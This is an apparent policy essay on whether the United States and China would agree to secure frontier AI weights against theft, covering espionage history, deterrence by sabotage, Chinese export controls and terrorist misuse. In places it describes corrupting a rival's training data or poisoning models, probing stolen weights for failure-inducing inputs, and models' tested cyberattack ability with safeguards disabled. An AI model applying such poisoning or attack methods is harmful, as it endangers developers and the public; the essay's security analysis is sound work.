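Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that stolen weights will become less valuable because advanced models are getting more expensive to run. When he wrote, ever larger training runs were reportedly bringing smaller improvements, and OpenAI had just shown that a model could give better answers if it used more computing on each question.

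Ord imagines that training stays at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while the computing spent on each task grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls every year, and would still have to pay for the computing behind every answer. Running the model as widely as the leading companies run theirs would cost much more than it cost to train. Chips that could have run a million copies before the hundredfold increase would run only ten thousand after it.

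Ord also uses a rule of thumb that multiplying the computing per answer by 100 improves a model about as much as multiplying the computing used to train it by 25. By this rule, a Chinese lab whose model was trained with a tenth as much computing as its American rival's could make up the difference by using about 27 times as much computing on each answer. It couldn't do this for millions of customers, but it might for a few important jobs, and then it would have less reason to steal.

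Ord was partly right, since the leading models of 2026 do reason at length before answering hard questions, and this is expensive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese developers because they can pay once for an expensive answer from an American model and then reuse it.

But American labs have since trained several generations of models stronger than GPT-4, and extra computing per answer would not have turned GPT-4 into Mythos. Ord himself notes that most ways of using more computing per answer stop helping at some point, and that a model at GPT-4's level given 100,000 times as much might waste most of it. The weights of a 2026 model therefore contain abilities that a thief couldn't get by running an older model for longer. The labs don't fully disclose what they spend on training and running each model, so outsiders can't say exactly how the balance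 between the two has shifted.

The argument also matters less for a thief who doesn't want millions of users. An intelligence service looking for flaws in foreign software might need only a few hundred copies of the model. If each search cost $1,000 in computing (another invented figure), 10,000 searches would cost $10 million, a small sum for a large state. China could also pay once to generate a stolen model's expensive answers, then train cheaper models on them.

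Ord's own paper describes a similar use inside the labs. A developer can give a strong model a lot of computing time, keep its best answers, and train the next model on them. DeepMind similarly improved AlphaGo Zero's play at Go by training it on the moves it chose after long searches. If a thief can use a stolen model to build a better one, the model can be worth stealing even if it is expensive to run.

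Ord's argument that a stolen model is worth less applies most strongly to a company that wants to serve the public, and much less to a state that wants the model for spying or research.

### The models most worth stealing

Lohn told the commission that until recently China had only limited reasons to steal American AI. He thinks the two countries have different goals. American companies want the most capable systems, whatever they cost, in the hope of building AI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself. China wants its models to be used as widely as possible, so it offers free ones that cost less to develop and are good enough for most purposes. China also blocks American AI services at home. As of April, it had not bought any of the American chips that Washington had decided to let it buy, apparently because it preferred to build up its own industry.

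A country with those aims wouldn't gain much from a large American model that is expensive to run. But Lohn says its motives for stealing models are growing, mainly because the best ones now give an advantage in cyber operations. In 2025, an AI system from XBOW topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws, ahead of every human. Anthropic's Mythos model then drew a lot of attention from security specialists. Anthropic hadn't made it publicly available, so China couldn't test it, and Lohn concluded that China could learn what it could do only by stealing it.

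Withholding a model makes it more valuable to a thief. Chinese companies can't distil a model they can't query, so they will probably take longer to match it. If they needed ten months instead of the six in the earlier example, a theft that took two months would give China eight months' use instead of four. A model that finds software flaws is also most useful to an attacker before defenders have it, because once they use it to find and fix the flaws in their own systems, there are fewer left for the attacker to find.

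American policy has strengthened this motive since Lohn testified, because Washington restricts Mythos 5 to approved American users. The restriction makes sense if the model is dangerous, but it leaves theft as one of the few ways for China to get it. China would therefore give up more by agreeing not to steal the weights of withheld models than those of public ones. But withheld models are also the ones the two governments have most reason to keep from terrorists.

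China could still get part of the benefit without the weights. Lohn says that AI companies are holding thousands of newly discovered, unrepaired flaws. A spy who stole a list of them could start using it immediately, without needing chips to run a model. A lab could guard its weights perfectly and still lose the list, because a different team and several outside companies may hold it.

A model that speeds up AI research would be worth even more, because its benefits could outlast it. Suppose a stolen model let Chinese researchers work 50% faster for four months. They would do six months' work in that time and keep the two-month gain after the model was out of date, so the value of the theft would not be limited to the length of the American lead. The gain would be smaller if China's progress were limited by experiments rather than by researchers, because experiments need chips.

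The American lab would have the same model, more chips and an earlier start, so theft alone would probably not put China ahead. But if each model greatly speeds up work on the next, a country without such a model could fall further behind every month. Lohn says American companies hope for this kind of runaway advantage. A Chinese government that expected it might see theft as its last chance to keep up, and refuse almost any deal that required giving it up. This is the best argument that the laggard would refuse mutual hardening, and it depends much more on a forecast about AI research than on anything China has gained from stolen weights so far.

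### What spying did for earlier laggards

The best measurement of how much a state can gain by stealing technology comes from East Germany. Its foreign intelligence service kept a database of what its informants in the West sent home, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it to study 1970 to 1989 in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*. The database lists 189,725 pieces of information, each with its date, the code name of its source and keywords describing the contents.

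The two economists used the keywords to match each item to an industry. They checked whether East German industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with the productivity of their West German counterparts over the next three years. They measured productivity as output from a given amount of labour and equipment, and allowed for how far behind each industry had started and how many patents each country was filing.

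In an earlier version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) tested whether spies had concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. One test used only information from informants who had been in place since 1970, before East Germany could have known which industries would do well later. Another looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Both tests gave larger effects than the main estimate. East German spying also had no clear effect on how other Western countries compared with West Germany, as one would expect if the stolen information was what helped.

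The published study concludes that without espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The earlier version of the study put East German productivity in 1989 at about 35% of the West German level, so without spying it would have been roughly 30%. That is a substantial gain from a fairly small intelligence service, but after twenty years of large-scale theft, East Germany was still only about a third as productive as West Germany.

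Spying helped most in electronics, its main target. In 1989 West German electronics was about five times as productive as East German electronics, and the earlier version estimates that the gap would have been six to seven times without espionage. The gap had still grown since 1972, so stealing slowed East Germany's decline in this fast-moving industry but did not reverse it. According to OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up," not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

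The study also found that espionage did much more for industries that were already close to West Germany's level. The effect in the closest quarter of industries was about three times that in the next quarter. This is probably because good engineers can make better use of what spies bring them. China has excellent AI engineers and is only months behind, so it should be able to make good use of stolen weights, but a country that close also has less to gain.

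The study also found that East German industries that received more stolen information filed fewer patents of their own, so spying seems to have replaced some domestic research. The earlier version of the paper estimates that if the spying had stopped, East Germany's own research would have offset about a quarter of the loss. If China responded to losing access in the same way, it would lose less than the full value of the stolen models, because some of the people who had been adapting them would build their own.

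East Germany isn't a close match for China today. It had a planned economy under a Western trade embargo, and its spies mostly brought home documents, which engineers had to understand before they could use them. BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of the research, mentions the planned economy and the embargo but suggests that the lessons may still apply to countries with strong central governments, including China. A thief can use stolen weights without knowing how the developer made the model, so the benefit should come sooner than it does with documents, but the thief may also learn less.

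Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 publicly known cases of economic espionage against American companies, of which 80% benefited China. Ten years after the thefts, American exports in the affected industries had fallen by 60%, but Chinese exports had not risen overall. They conclude that Chinese companies couldn't take full advantage of what they had obtained. The data cover only cases that became public, which may be the clumsier ones, and exports are a poor measure of military or scientific benefits. Still, the results suggest that the harm theft has done to American companies is a poor guide to how much China would lose from an agreement.

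The Soviet atomic bomb is the most famous case of a laggard catching up with the help of spies. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists on the American bomb project, each gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test in August 1949. The historian David Holloway judged that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this intelligence, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). On that estimate, spying saved them two to three years.

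Others think the spying saved less time. In 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* mentions a more recent estimate of six months to two years. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists spent so long checking what the spies had sent. But he accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty, according to the essay *Nuclear espionage and AI governance*.

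None of these estimates comes from a checkable calculation, and Holloway's looks like an expert's guess. But nobody in this debate thinks the Soviet Union needed its spies to get the bomb. Holloway points out that Soviet scientists could use the stolen secrets because they were already so advanced. The same skill meant they would soon have built a bomb without the secrets.

Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, says that a shortage of uranium and a ruined heavy industry slowed the Soviet bomb project more than physics did. Spies could not make up for missing factories by sending a design. China's shortage of advanced chips is a similar constraint, but stolen weights are more like a finished bomb than a design for one, because a country with enough chips could run a stolen model immediately and make as many copies as it liked. The Soviet Union needed four years after the first American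 test to build a bomb from a stolen design.

Saving a year or two can still matter a great deal. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the Americans would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he believed the Soviet bomb would deter them. *Nuclear espionage and AI governance* argues that without the spies, the Korean War might have started later or not at all. Similarly, a few months with a stolen model might give China some useful research in a quiet year, but in a crisis over Taiwan, a model that could break into American networks might be worth more than everything China had gained through distillation.

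## What the leader loses, and what the laggard's own secrets gain

States spy on their rivals to find out what they can do and to keep a way of stopping them, as well as to catch up. If Chinese labs became hard to enter, American spies would lose some of their ability to do the first two. The argument that China would refuse mutual hardening leaves out this loss, because it assumes that the United States has little to steal in return. That assumption is nearly true if the only reason to steal a model is to catch up, since a country with the better model gains little by running the worse one.

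### What American spies want from Chinese labs

American officials can't be sure how far ahead of China they are, since estimates in June ranged from almost nothing to nine months. A government can hold back a dangerous model for testing if it believes it has a nine-month lead, but it will be tempted to skip the tests if it believes it has only a few weeks. If American engineers had a copy of a Chinese lab's best unreleased model, they could measure the gap directly by running the tests they use on their own models.

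Spies can also warn of a dangerous project. Satellite pictures show a new data centre and its power supply, but they look much the same whether the computers are answering customers' questions or training a model to break into foreign networks. To find out which, a government needs an informant in the lab or access to the lab's systems. An intruder with that access may also be able to delay the project by corrupting the training data or crashing a training run.

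Most of this doesn't require the weights. A page of test results or an engineer's email can show how good a model is, and either is small enough to get out quickly under a cap on outgoing data that would delay a terabyte for days. American intelligence could therefore still get much of what it wants under an agreement that only made Chinese labs encrypt their weights and limit copying. It would lose more if the labs also vetted and monitored their staff and cut their networks off from the outside.

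A Chinese model's weights can be useful to a spy even if the model is no better than American ones. Someone with a copy can search at leisure for inputs that make the model fail, which would help against a model that guards a military network. Models can also repeat parts of their training data, so the weights of a model trained on state secrets may reveal some of them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

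The best-known case for being able to disrupt a rival's AI project is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work. A state that controlled a superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks, could dominate every other state. A state that built one and lost control of it would endanger them all, so rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if each state knows the others would wreck its project before it was finished, none will try to build a superintelligence.

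They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning to, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It gives three precedents: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These show that a state can sabotage a rival's weapons programme, but not that the threat of sabotage will stop a rival from starting one, and North Korea built a bomb despite the sabotage.

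The same paper notes that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Hardening weakens both conditions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A government whose training run fails may not know whether a rival or a bug was responsible, and can let the matter drop, but it couldn't ignore a missile strike. The threat of a strike is therefore harder to believe, and carrying it out could start a war.

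Yet Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want labs to keep their weights from terrorists and other "rogue actors", which means hardening the labs. They answer in part that this half of their strategy is aimed at rogue actors, not great powers. They also count transparency into data centres among the measures that would keep deterrence stable. Together, these proposals call for labs that a gang can't enter but that a superpower can still observe and disrupt, which is roughly what SL3 provides. That balance may not last, because models like Mythos can find software flaws that once took a state's best hackers. As criminals get similar tools, labs will need stronger defences just to keep them out, and those defences will stop more spies as well.

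Protecting weights from theft still leaves some kinds of sabotage possible. A limit on how much data can leave a building does not protect its power lines or cooling. Gladstone's warning about cheap attacks on American data centres presumably applies to Chinese ones as well. Two states could therefore make their weights very hard to steal and still be able to stop each other's training. They would mostly lose the quieter methods, such as corrupting a model without its developers noticing, because these need the same access to a lab's network as theft does.

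The United States would lose less by hardening if MAIM wouldn't work anyway, and several critics doubt that it would. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal admits. A state that misjudges a rival's progress could act too late or attack a harmless project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that there has to be some level of progress that a rival can both detect and interrupt before the dangerous system exists. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts the scheme as a whole. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend it and maintain that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage.

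That prediction may well be right even if the threat deters nobody, because a frightened government could attack a data centre without a theory of deterrence. But in that case the ability to sabotage a rival makes conflict more likely, and the United States would have less reason to want both sides to keep that ability.

The threat of sabotage is also worth more to the laggard than to the leader, because the leader is more likely to build superintelligence first. *Before parity*, a China Books Review essay written the month before the Beijing summit, argues that China has more incentive to sabotage American AI the further behind it thinks it is. If American labs become very hard to enter, China loses a way of slowing the United States as well as a way of copying its models. This loss adds to *S*, the value of what the laggard gives up, but again only where the agreement makes American labs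 more secure than they would have been anyway. The ability to disrupt a Chinese project is useful to the United States mainly as insurance against being overtaken.

### Whether leaky security keeps the peace

Some writers on AI competition see an advantage in poor security. If each country's spies can follow the other's work, neither can pull far ahead in secret, and each has less reason to fear a surprise. Leaks might even make labs more willing to accept formal inspections, since inspectors would reveal little that the other side's spies hadn't already seen.

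On this view, China could sometimes benefit from American spying. If American officials wrongly believed a Chinese lab was weeks away from superintelligence, they might abandon their own safety tests or attack the lab. An informant with the lab's real test results could reassure them, which would make China safer. So *P*, the value to China of better protecting its secrets from American spies, isn't simply equal to what the spies lose.

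But a government that leaves its labs open so that its rival can look inside also leaves them open to others, including terrorists. Spies' reports are also patchy, and a half-understood message about a breakthrough could cause the panic that transparency is supposed to prevent.

Thefts can also cause conflict. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises about a race to build powerful AI, concludes that losing an AI system or critical algorithmic secrets through a security failure is one of the most likely triggers of a full-scale conventional or nuclear war late in such a race. This is weak evidence, because what happens in an exercise depends on what its players and designers find plausible, but it is reason enough not to rely on leaks to keep the peace.

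The two governments could get some of the same reassurance by allowing mutual inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were and allowed inspectors close to sensitive missiles and warheads. Inspectors report to the government that sent them, so their visits don't create a security gap that gangs could exploit.

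Inspections can also endanger the state being inspected. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies to AI a theory by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control often fails because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance would also reveal enough to threaten that state's security. Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests that this problem is hardest to solve when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and the technology is spread throughout the economy. Both conditions apply to AI. The same model can check a bank's software for flaws and look for flaws in an army's, and the same data centre can serve both customers.

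An inspector in a data centre could also learn what hardware is there and where it is vulnerable, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). The paper suggests that some monitoring devices might avoid this by working independently of the chips' design. *The Manhattan Trap* makes a fairly hopeful case that states could control superintelligence even with imperfect monitoring, arguing that a race to build it would be self-defeating for whoever took part.

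Washington could learn much of what it wants to know about China's progress without entering a data centre if each government ran an agreed set of tests on its labs' unreleased models and shared the scores with the other. Neither would have to hand over weights or describe its defences. Either could leave out its best model, so the scores would establish only a minimum for what the other side can do. The United States would still need spies, but they would no longer be its only source.

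### What China has begun to protect

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the list of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence (Announcement No. 48; 商务部, 2026). The draft adds 40 technologies. Twenty-three are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

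The draft bans the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restricts the export of the other 26, according to Xinhua. It bans exports of AI that generates malicious code and keeps altering it, and restricts exports of AI that helps find software flaws, the ability that alarmed American officials about Mythos. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft also bans exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. An American intelligence agency would probably want those models more than any Chinese chatbot.

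An annex gives the scope of each entry. The ministry's spokesperson said that most entries have specific technical thresholds and that products made with the listed technologies are exempt. For polysilicon, a material for solar panels, the draft covers production lines that make at least 30,000 tonnes a year. The AI entries that Xinhua and Global Times describe depend more on what a system does, or on which data went into it. The ministry expects that companies will still be free to export the great majority of AI technology.

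The draft's rules for AI models depend on whether restricted technology leaves China. A company that installs a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad is exporting it. If the company installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad, where it keeps more control, it can get an automatic licence. It needs no licence to let foreigners use the model through an app, a website or an API, which lets a customer's software send the model questions and receive its answers, or to put a lightweight version on users' own devices. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) points out that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could therefore continue to expand abroad.

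Because the draft exempts APIs, it would protect the weights of restricted models but not their outputs. A foreign company could distil a restricted Chinese model through its API, much as American agencies accuse Chinese companies of distilling American ones. The draft would also license open-source releases almost automatically, which fits poorly with reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed.

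Part of the announcement took effect on 16 October. Companies must now register with the ministry before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign buyer take control of its owner. They must name both parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and estimate the price. Deals already under way on that date must be registered too. The spokesperson said the ministry wanted to learn how much demand there was for such exports and to guard against their risks. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and no final list appears to have come out by early December. Companies must keep registering until one takes effect.

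The ministry had earlier discussed stricter limits. In July, Reuters reported that it had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that the talks covered limits on foreigners downloading weights and on companies sending important training data abroad. Companies warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The October draft restricts downloads less than those talks suggested, though nobody has said publicly that the warnings were the reason.

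Nusca (2026) reported in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* that officials in the July talks also raised the possibility of treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as a national-security offence. According to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), the offence would fall under the National Security Law of 2015 and cover companies' proprietary models. Announcement No. 48 doesn't create such an offence.

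Beijing has protected its AI companies in other ways. Earlier in 2026 it blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

Export rules bind companies that mean to obey the law, and the threat of prison might deter an engineer in Hangzhou but not an American hacker working from Maryland, so none of these measures is hardening. They are still good evidence that Chinese officials think their companies have something worth protecting. The Chinese analysts whom Global Times quotes say that China once relied on imported technology but now exports its own, and so has to keep its core technologies from flowing out. The ministry itself called the revision routine and said it "does not target any specific country, region or entity", according to China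 Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026).

The ministry also gave a reason that bears directly on the purpose of mutual hardening, saying that non-state actors or malicious entities could endanger China's national security and humanity as a whole if they obtained tools such as AI that writes malicious code. China's public statements on the September talks with Washington had not mentioned non-state actors.

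### What an agreement would add to Chinese secrecy

China is a laggard with models of its own to protect. But the more determined it is to guard them, the less an agreement adds to what it would do anyway. As with *S*, only the difference the agreement makes counts towards *P*. *C*, the cost to China of securing its own weights, should likewise leave out whatever China would have spent without an agreement. China's determination to guard its models therefore reduces both what the agreement gives it and what the agreement costs it.

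An American promise not to steal could in principle give China much more, because it would also rule out the thefts that Chinese security couldn't stop. Such a promise would be worth most to whichever country had the weaker defences. But China couldn't verify it either, so it would keep paying for the same guards and encrypted hardware.

American companies might also have something to learn from Chinese labs. Chinese developers have had to build good models with fewer advanced chips, and an American lab could use their efficient training methods with far more chips. Many of these methods are already public because Chinese companies have published much of their work. If they keep more of it secret, the second premise of the argument for refusal, that the leader has little to steal, will become less true.

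### A leader that may not stay ahead

How lopsided an agreement is also depends on how long it lasts, because the United States may not always lead. RANE reports that China's GLM-5.2 is almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. AsiaOne reported in October that American chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but that Chinese companies are finding ways around the controls.

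The effect of this uncertainty is easy to work out in a simple case. Let *r* be the chance that the United States is ahead at some future date, and let *V* be what the country behind would gain, and the country ahead would lose, from a successful theft. Assume that whichever country is behind will steal successfully unless a rule prevents it. If such a rule worked, it would be worth

*r* × *V* − (1 − *r*) × *V* = (2*r* − 1) × *V*

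to the United States, and would cost China the same amount. In the earlier example, a stolen model gave China four months' use of something better than it could build. If the United States is 90% likely to be ahead, the rule costs China 3.2 months on average. If the United States is only 60% likely to be ahead, the cost falls to 0.8 months, and at even odds it disappears.

The two governments may also disagree about *r*, especially if McGuire is right that China still believes it can catch up. If Washington puts its own chance of being ahead in ten years at 90%, and Beijing puts it at 40%, each should expect the rule to work in its favour, so both could sign even though they can't both be right. Even governments that agreed on the odds might want the rule as insurance, if each would suffer more from losing a lead than it would gain from catching up.

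This works much better for a long agreement than for a short one. The United States will very probably stay ahead in AI overall for the next year, so China would bear nearly the full loss from a one-year rule. It might prefer to wait until it has caught up. *Before parity* similarly argues that, if the nuclear age is any guide, credible talks on controlling AI won't be possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. But a long agreement has to survive a change in which country leads, when the country that has just fallen behind will have a new reason to cheat.

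The essay still urges Washington to settle some rules while it is ahead. It proposes that when a model crosses a defined capability threshold, its developer's country should give others time to strengthen their defences, and that China should promise the same restraint if one of its models overtakes America's. It also calls for both governments to declare a shared interest in keeping the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors. An American government that expected to lead forever would gain little from the Chinese promise, but one that thought it might be behind in 2030 would be securing protection while it still had something to offer in return.

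A country can also lead in one field and trail in another. Announcement No. 48 adds 12 solar technologies to China's export list, and China leads in solar manufacturing and has secrets to guard there. Beijing would gain more from a broad rule against stealing technology, which would protect its solar factories, than from a rule that covers only AI model weights.

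## How far fear of terrorists unites the two states

The reply to the argument for refusal depends on *T*, which is how much each state values the reduction in terrorist danger that an agreement brings. Even a state with very secure labs could want an agreement, because terrorists can steal from the other state's labs instead.

### The lowest dike

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated what he called a weakest-link problem with a low-lying island where each citizen builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everybody, so a citizen gains nothing by building higher than his neighbours. Similarly, if two countries have comparable AI models, a group that wants to steal one will target the less secure lab. Kyle Chan describes a related problem in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese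 members of its dialogue with Tsinghua University. He warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users seek out the least restrictive model in either country.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal gang has a 10% chance of stealing a model from an American lab and a 30% chance of stealing an equally dangerous one from a Chinese lab. Hardening would cut either figure to 5%. If the gang tries only the easier lab, its chance of getting a model is:

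| | China does nothing | China hardens |
|---|---|---|
| The United States does nothing | 30% | 10% |
| The United States hardens | 30% | 5% |

If a gang can try only one lab, American hardening alone does not reduce the risk, while Chinese hardening lowers it by 20 percentage points for both countries. China therefore has good reason to harden even without an agreement, and the United States has good reason to help it. A gang that could try both labs would succeed at least once 37% of the time, and American hardening alone would lower that only to about 34%.

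An agreement would add most if the two countries were equally exposed. If the risk of theft were 30% at both labs, neither country could protect itself by hardening alone, but together they could cut the risk to 5%. If that were worth the cost, neither would want to cheat, because its own lab would become the easier one to rob. The countries would therefore have much less reason to break a promise to secure weights than a promise not to steal them, though each would still have to believe that the other was keeping it.

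The result changes if American models are clearly stronger. Suppose an attack with a stolen American model would do 100 units of damage to each country, and one with a stolen Chinese model only 20. A gang that wants to do as much damage as possible would target the American lab, because a 10% chance of 100 gives an expected damage of 10, while a 30% chance of 20 gives only 6. If China hardens alone, the expected damage stays at 10. If the United States hardens alone, the expected damage from targeting the American lab is only 5, so the gang turns to the Chinese lab, where it is 6. An agreement that both harden would reduce the expected damage only to 5.

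If America has a large lead, China's safety from terrorists depends mostly on security at American labs, which also keeps out Chinese spies. China has little to offer in return, since few terrorists would target its labs. The weakest-link problem gives the two states a much better reason to agree when their models are close in capability.

### What the two governments have said

Hass and Chan report in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that, before the Beijing summit in May, US Treasury officials said publicly that the presidents would discuss "security and threats from nonstate actors". During the summit, Bessent spoke of keeping such actors from getting hold of the models, which appears to be the closest either government has come to naming theft by terrorists.

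In its formal documents, the US government has dealt with theft by adversaries separately from criminal use of AI. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes it US policy to protect intellectual property from "theft by adversaries". Another section tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order doesn't mention criminals or terrorists stealing the AI itself.

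That month Trump also signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gives defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to secure America's most advanced AI. They may help companies vet staff, practise against mock attacks, protect data centres and resist distillation. The stated purpose is an advantage over adversaries, and the memorandum never mentions non-state actors. This is further evidence that Washington means to harden American labs without waiting for Beijing, and for reasons that don't depend on terrorism.

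China's clearest warning about terrorists came before the 2026 talks, in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. China Daily quotes it as saying that, without effective governance, extremists or terrorists could use AI to learn how to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework attributes the danger to weapons knowledge in training data and to tools that let a model look up more. The Carnegie Endowment called this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI models inevitably learn such knowledge in training. But the warning is about what people could learn from a model, and the quoted passage doesn't mention stealing one.

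In July 2026 Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that countries should "prevent abuses and malicious use" of AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the conference chair's statement called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist groups and international criminal networks. These statements and the commerce ministry's October remarks on non-state actors show that the worry isn't only American.

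Yet China has said little about terrorists when announcing talks with the United States. The foreign ministry's statement in May, as quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), is about developing and governing AI for the common good and does not mention non-state actors. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua, says Beijing has not publicly set out an agenda for the dialogue and has left the United States to propose most of the topics. American officials have also become vaguer. The White House's September announcement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, refers only to risks and benefits. In November, Bessent spoke of guarding against "shared risk", according to The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026).

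Chinese scholars have been more forthcoming. Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest area for early cooperation, and suggests that the two governments agree on voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyberattacks. In the Brookings collection, Zheng Lefeng writes that the two countries perceive the threat in much the same way, and that the issue is mainly technical governance, not the balance of power. Chan proposes common rules on what models should refuse to do, information sharing about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline.

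Zheng is right about measures like Chan's, because China could adopt all of them and go on spying. But hardening does affect the balance of power. None of the four essays in the collection proposes securing weights against theft, although Zheng wants to limit terrorists' access to the most dangerous capabilities. Two governments could therefore agree completely about the danger from terrorists and still prefer to deal with it through refusals and customer screening, neither of which works against someone who already has the weights.

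### What a terrorist group could do with stolen weights

The best public evidence concerns cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network of about twenty machines. Breaking in and taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

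The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models' scores are a reasonable guide to what someone with stolen weights could do. But the testers also gave the models a way into the network, and nobody was defending it, so the results show a danger to small, badly protected organisations more than to a large bank. In a harder test, on 41 real flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, the best models found a way to run arbitrary code in about half the cases, while Kimi K3 never did. These results are from July, so they probably understate what the best models can do now.

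Each attempt is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a full-length attack on the simulated network at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model.

Those are prices for using a company's service, but a thief would have to run the weights on other machines. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A group that wants only one copy can rent the hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. If a chip holds 200 gigabytes and costs $5 an hour to rent, sixteen would hold the model with some room to spare, for less than $60,000 a month. Many criminal gangs could afford that, though they would have to hide their identity from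 the cloud company.

A small terrorist group could use one copy of a model to plan an attack on a hospital's computers or answer its questions about a virus, but not to search the world's software for flaws. A group that stole Mythos would get only the model, whereas Anthropic's alarming results with it, Webster points out, also took a team of security experts and an enormous amount of computing.

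There is less evidence about biological weapons, where the damage could be worst. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. That doesn't show whether the model's answers would help anyone make a weapon. Chan thinks AI could guide non-experts through obtaining materials, producing a pathogen and spreading it. If he is right, a single stolen copy could endanger both countries, and *T* would be large even if the chance of such an attack were small.

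The groups that could steal a model mostly differ from those that would gain most from it. A gang able to break into a leading lab already has good hackers, while a terrorist cell that needs help with biology probably couldn't break in. But the cell could buy a copy from the gang or wait for a thief to post one online. Nobody can recall the weights once enough people have downloaded them, so a single theft by a reckless gang could arm groups unable to steal a model themselves.

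### Weights that anyone can download

Terrorists may not need to steal model weights, because Chinese companies publish the weights of models that are close to the best. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its full weights on 27 July, according to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests.

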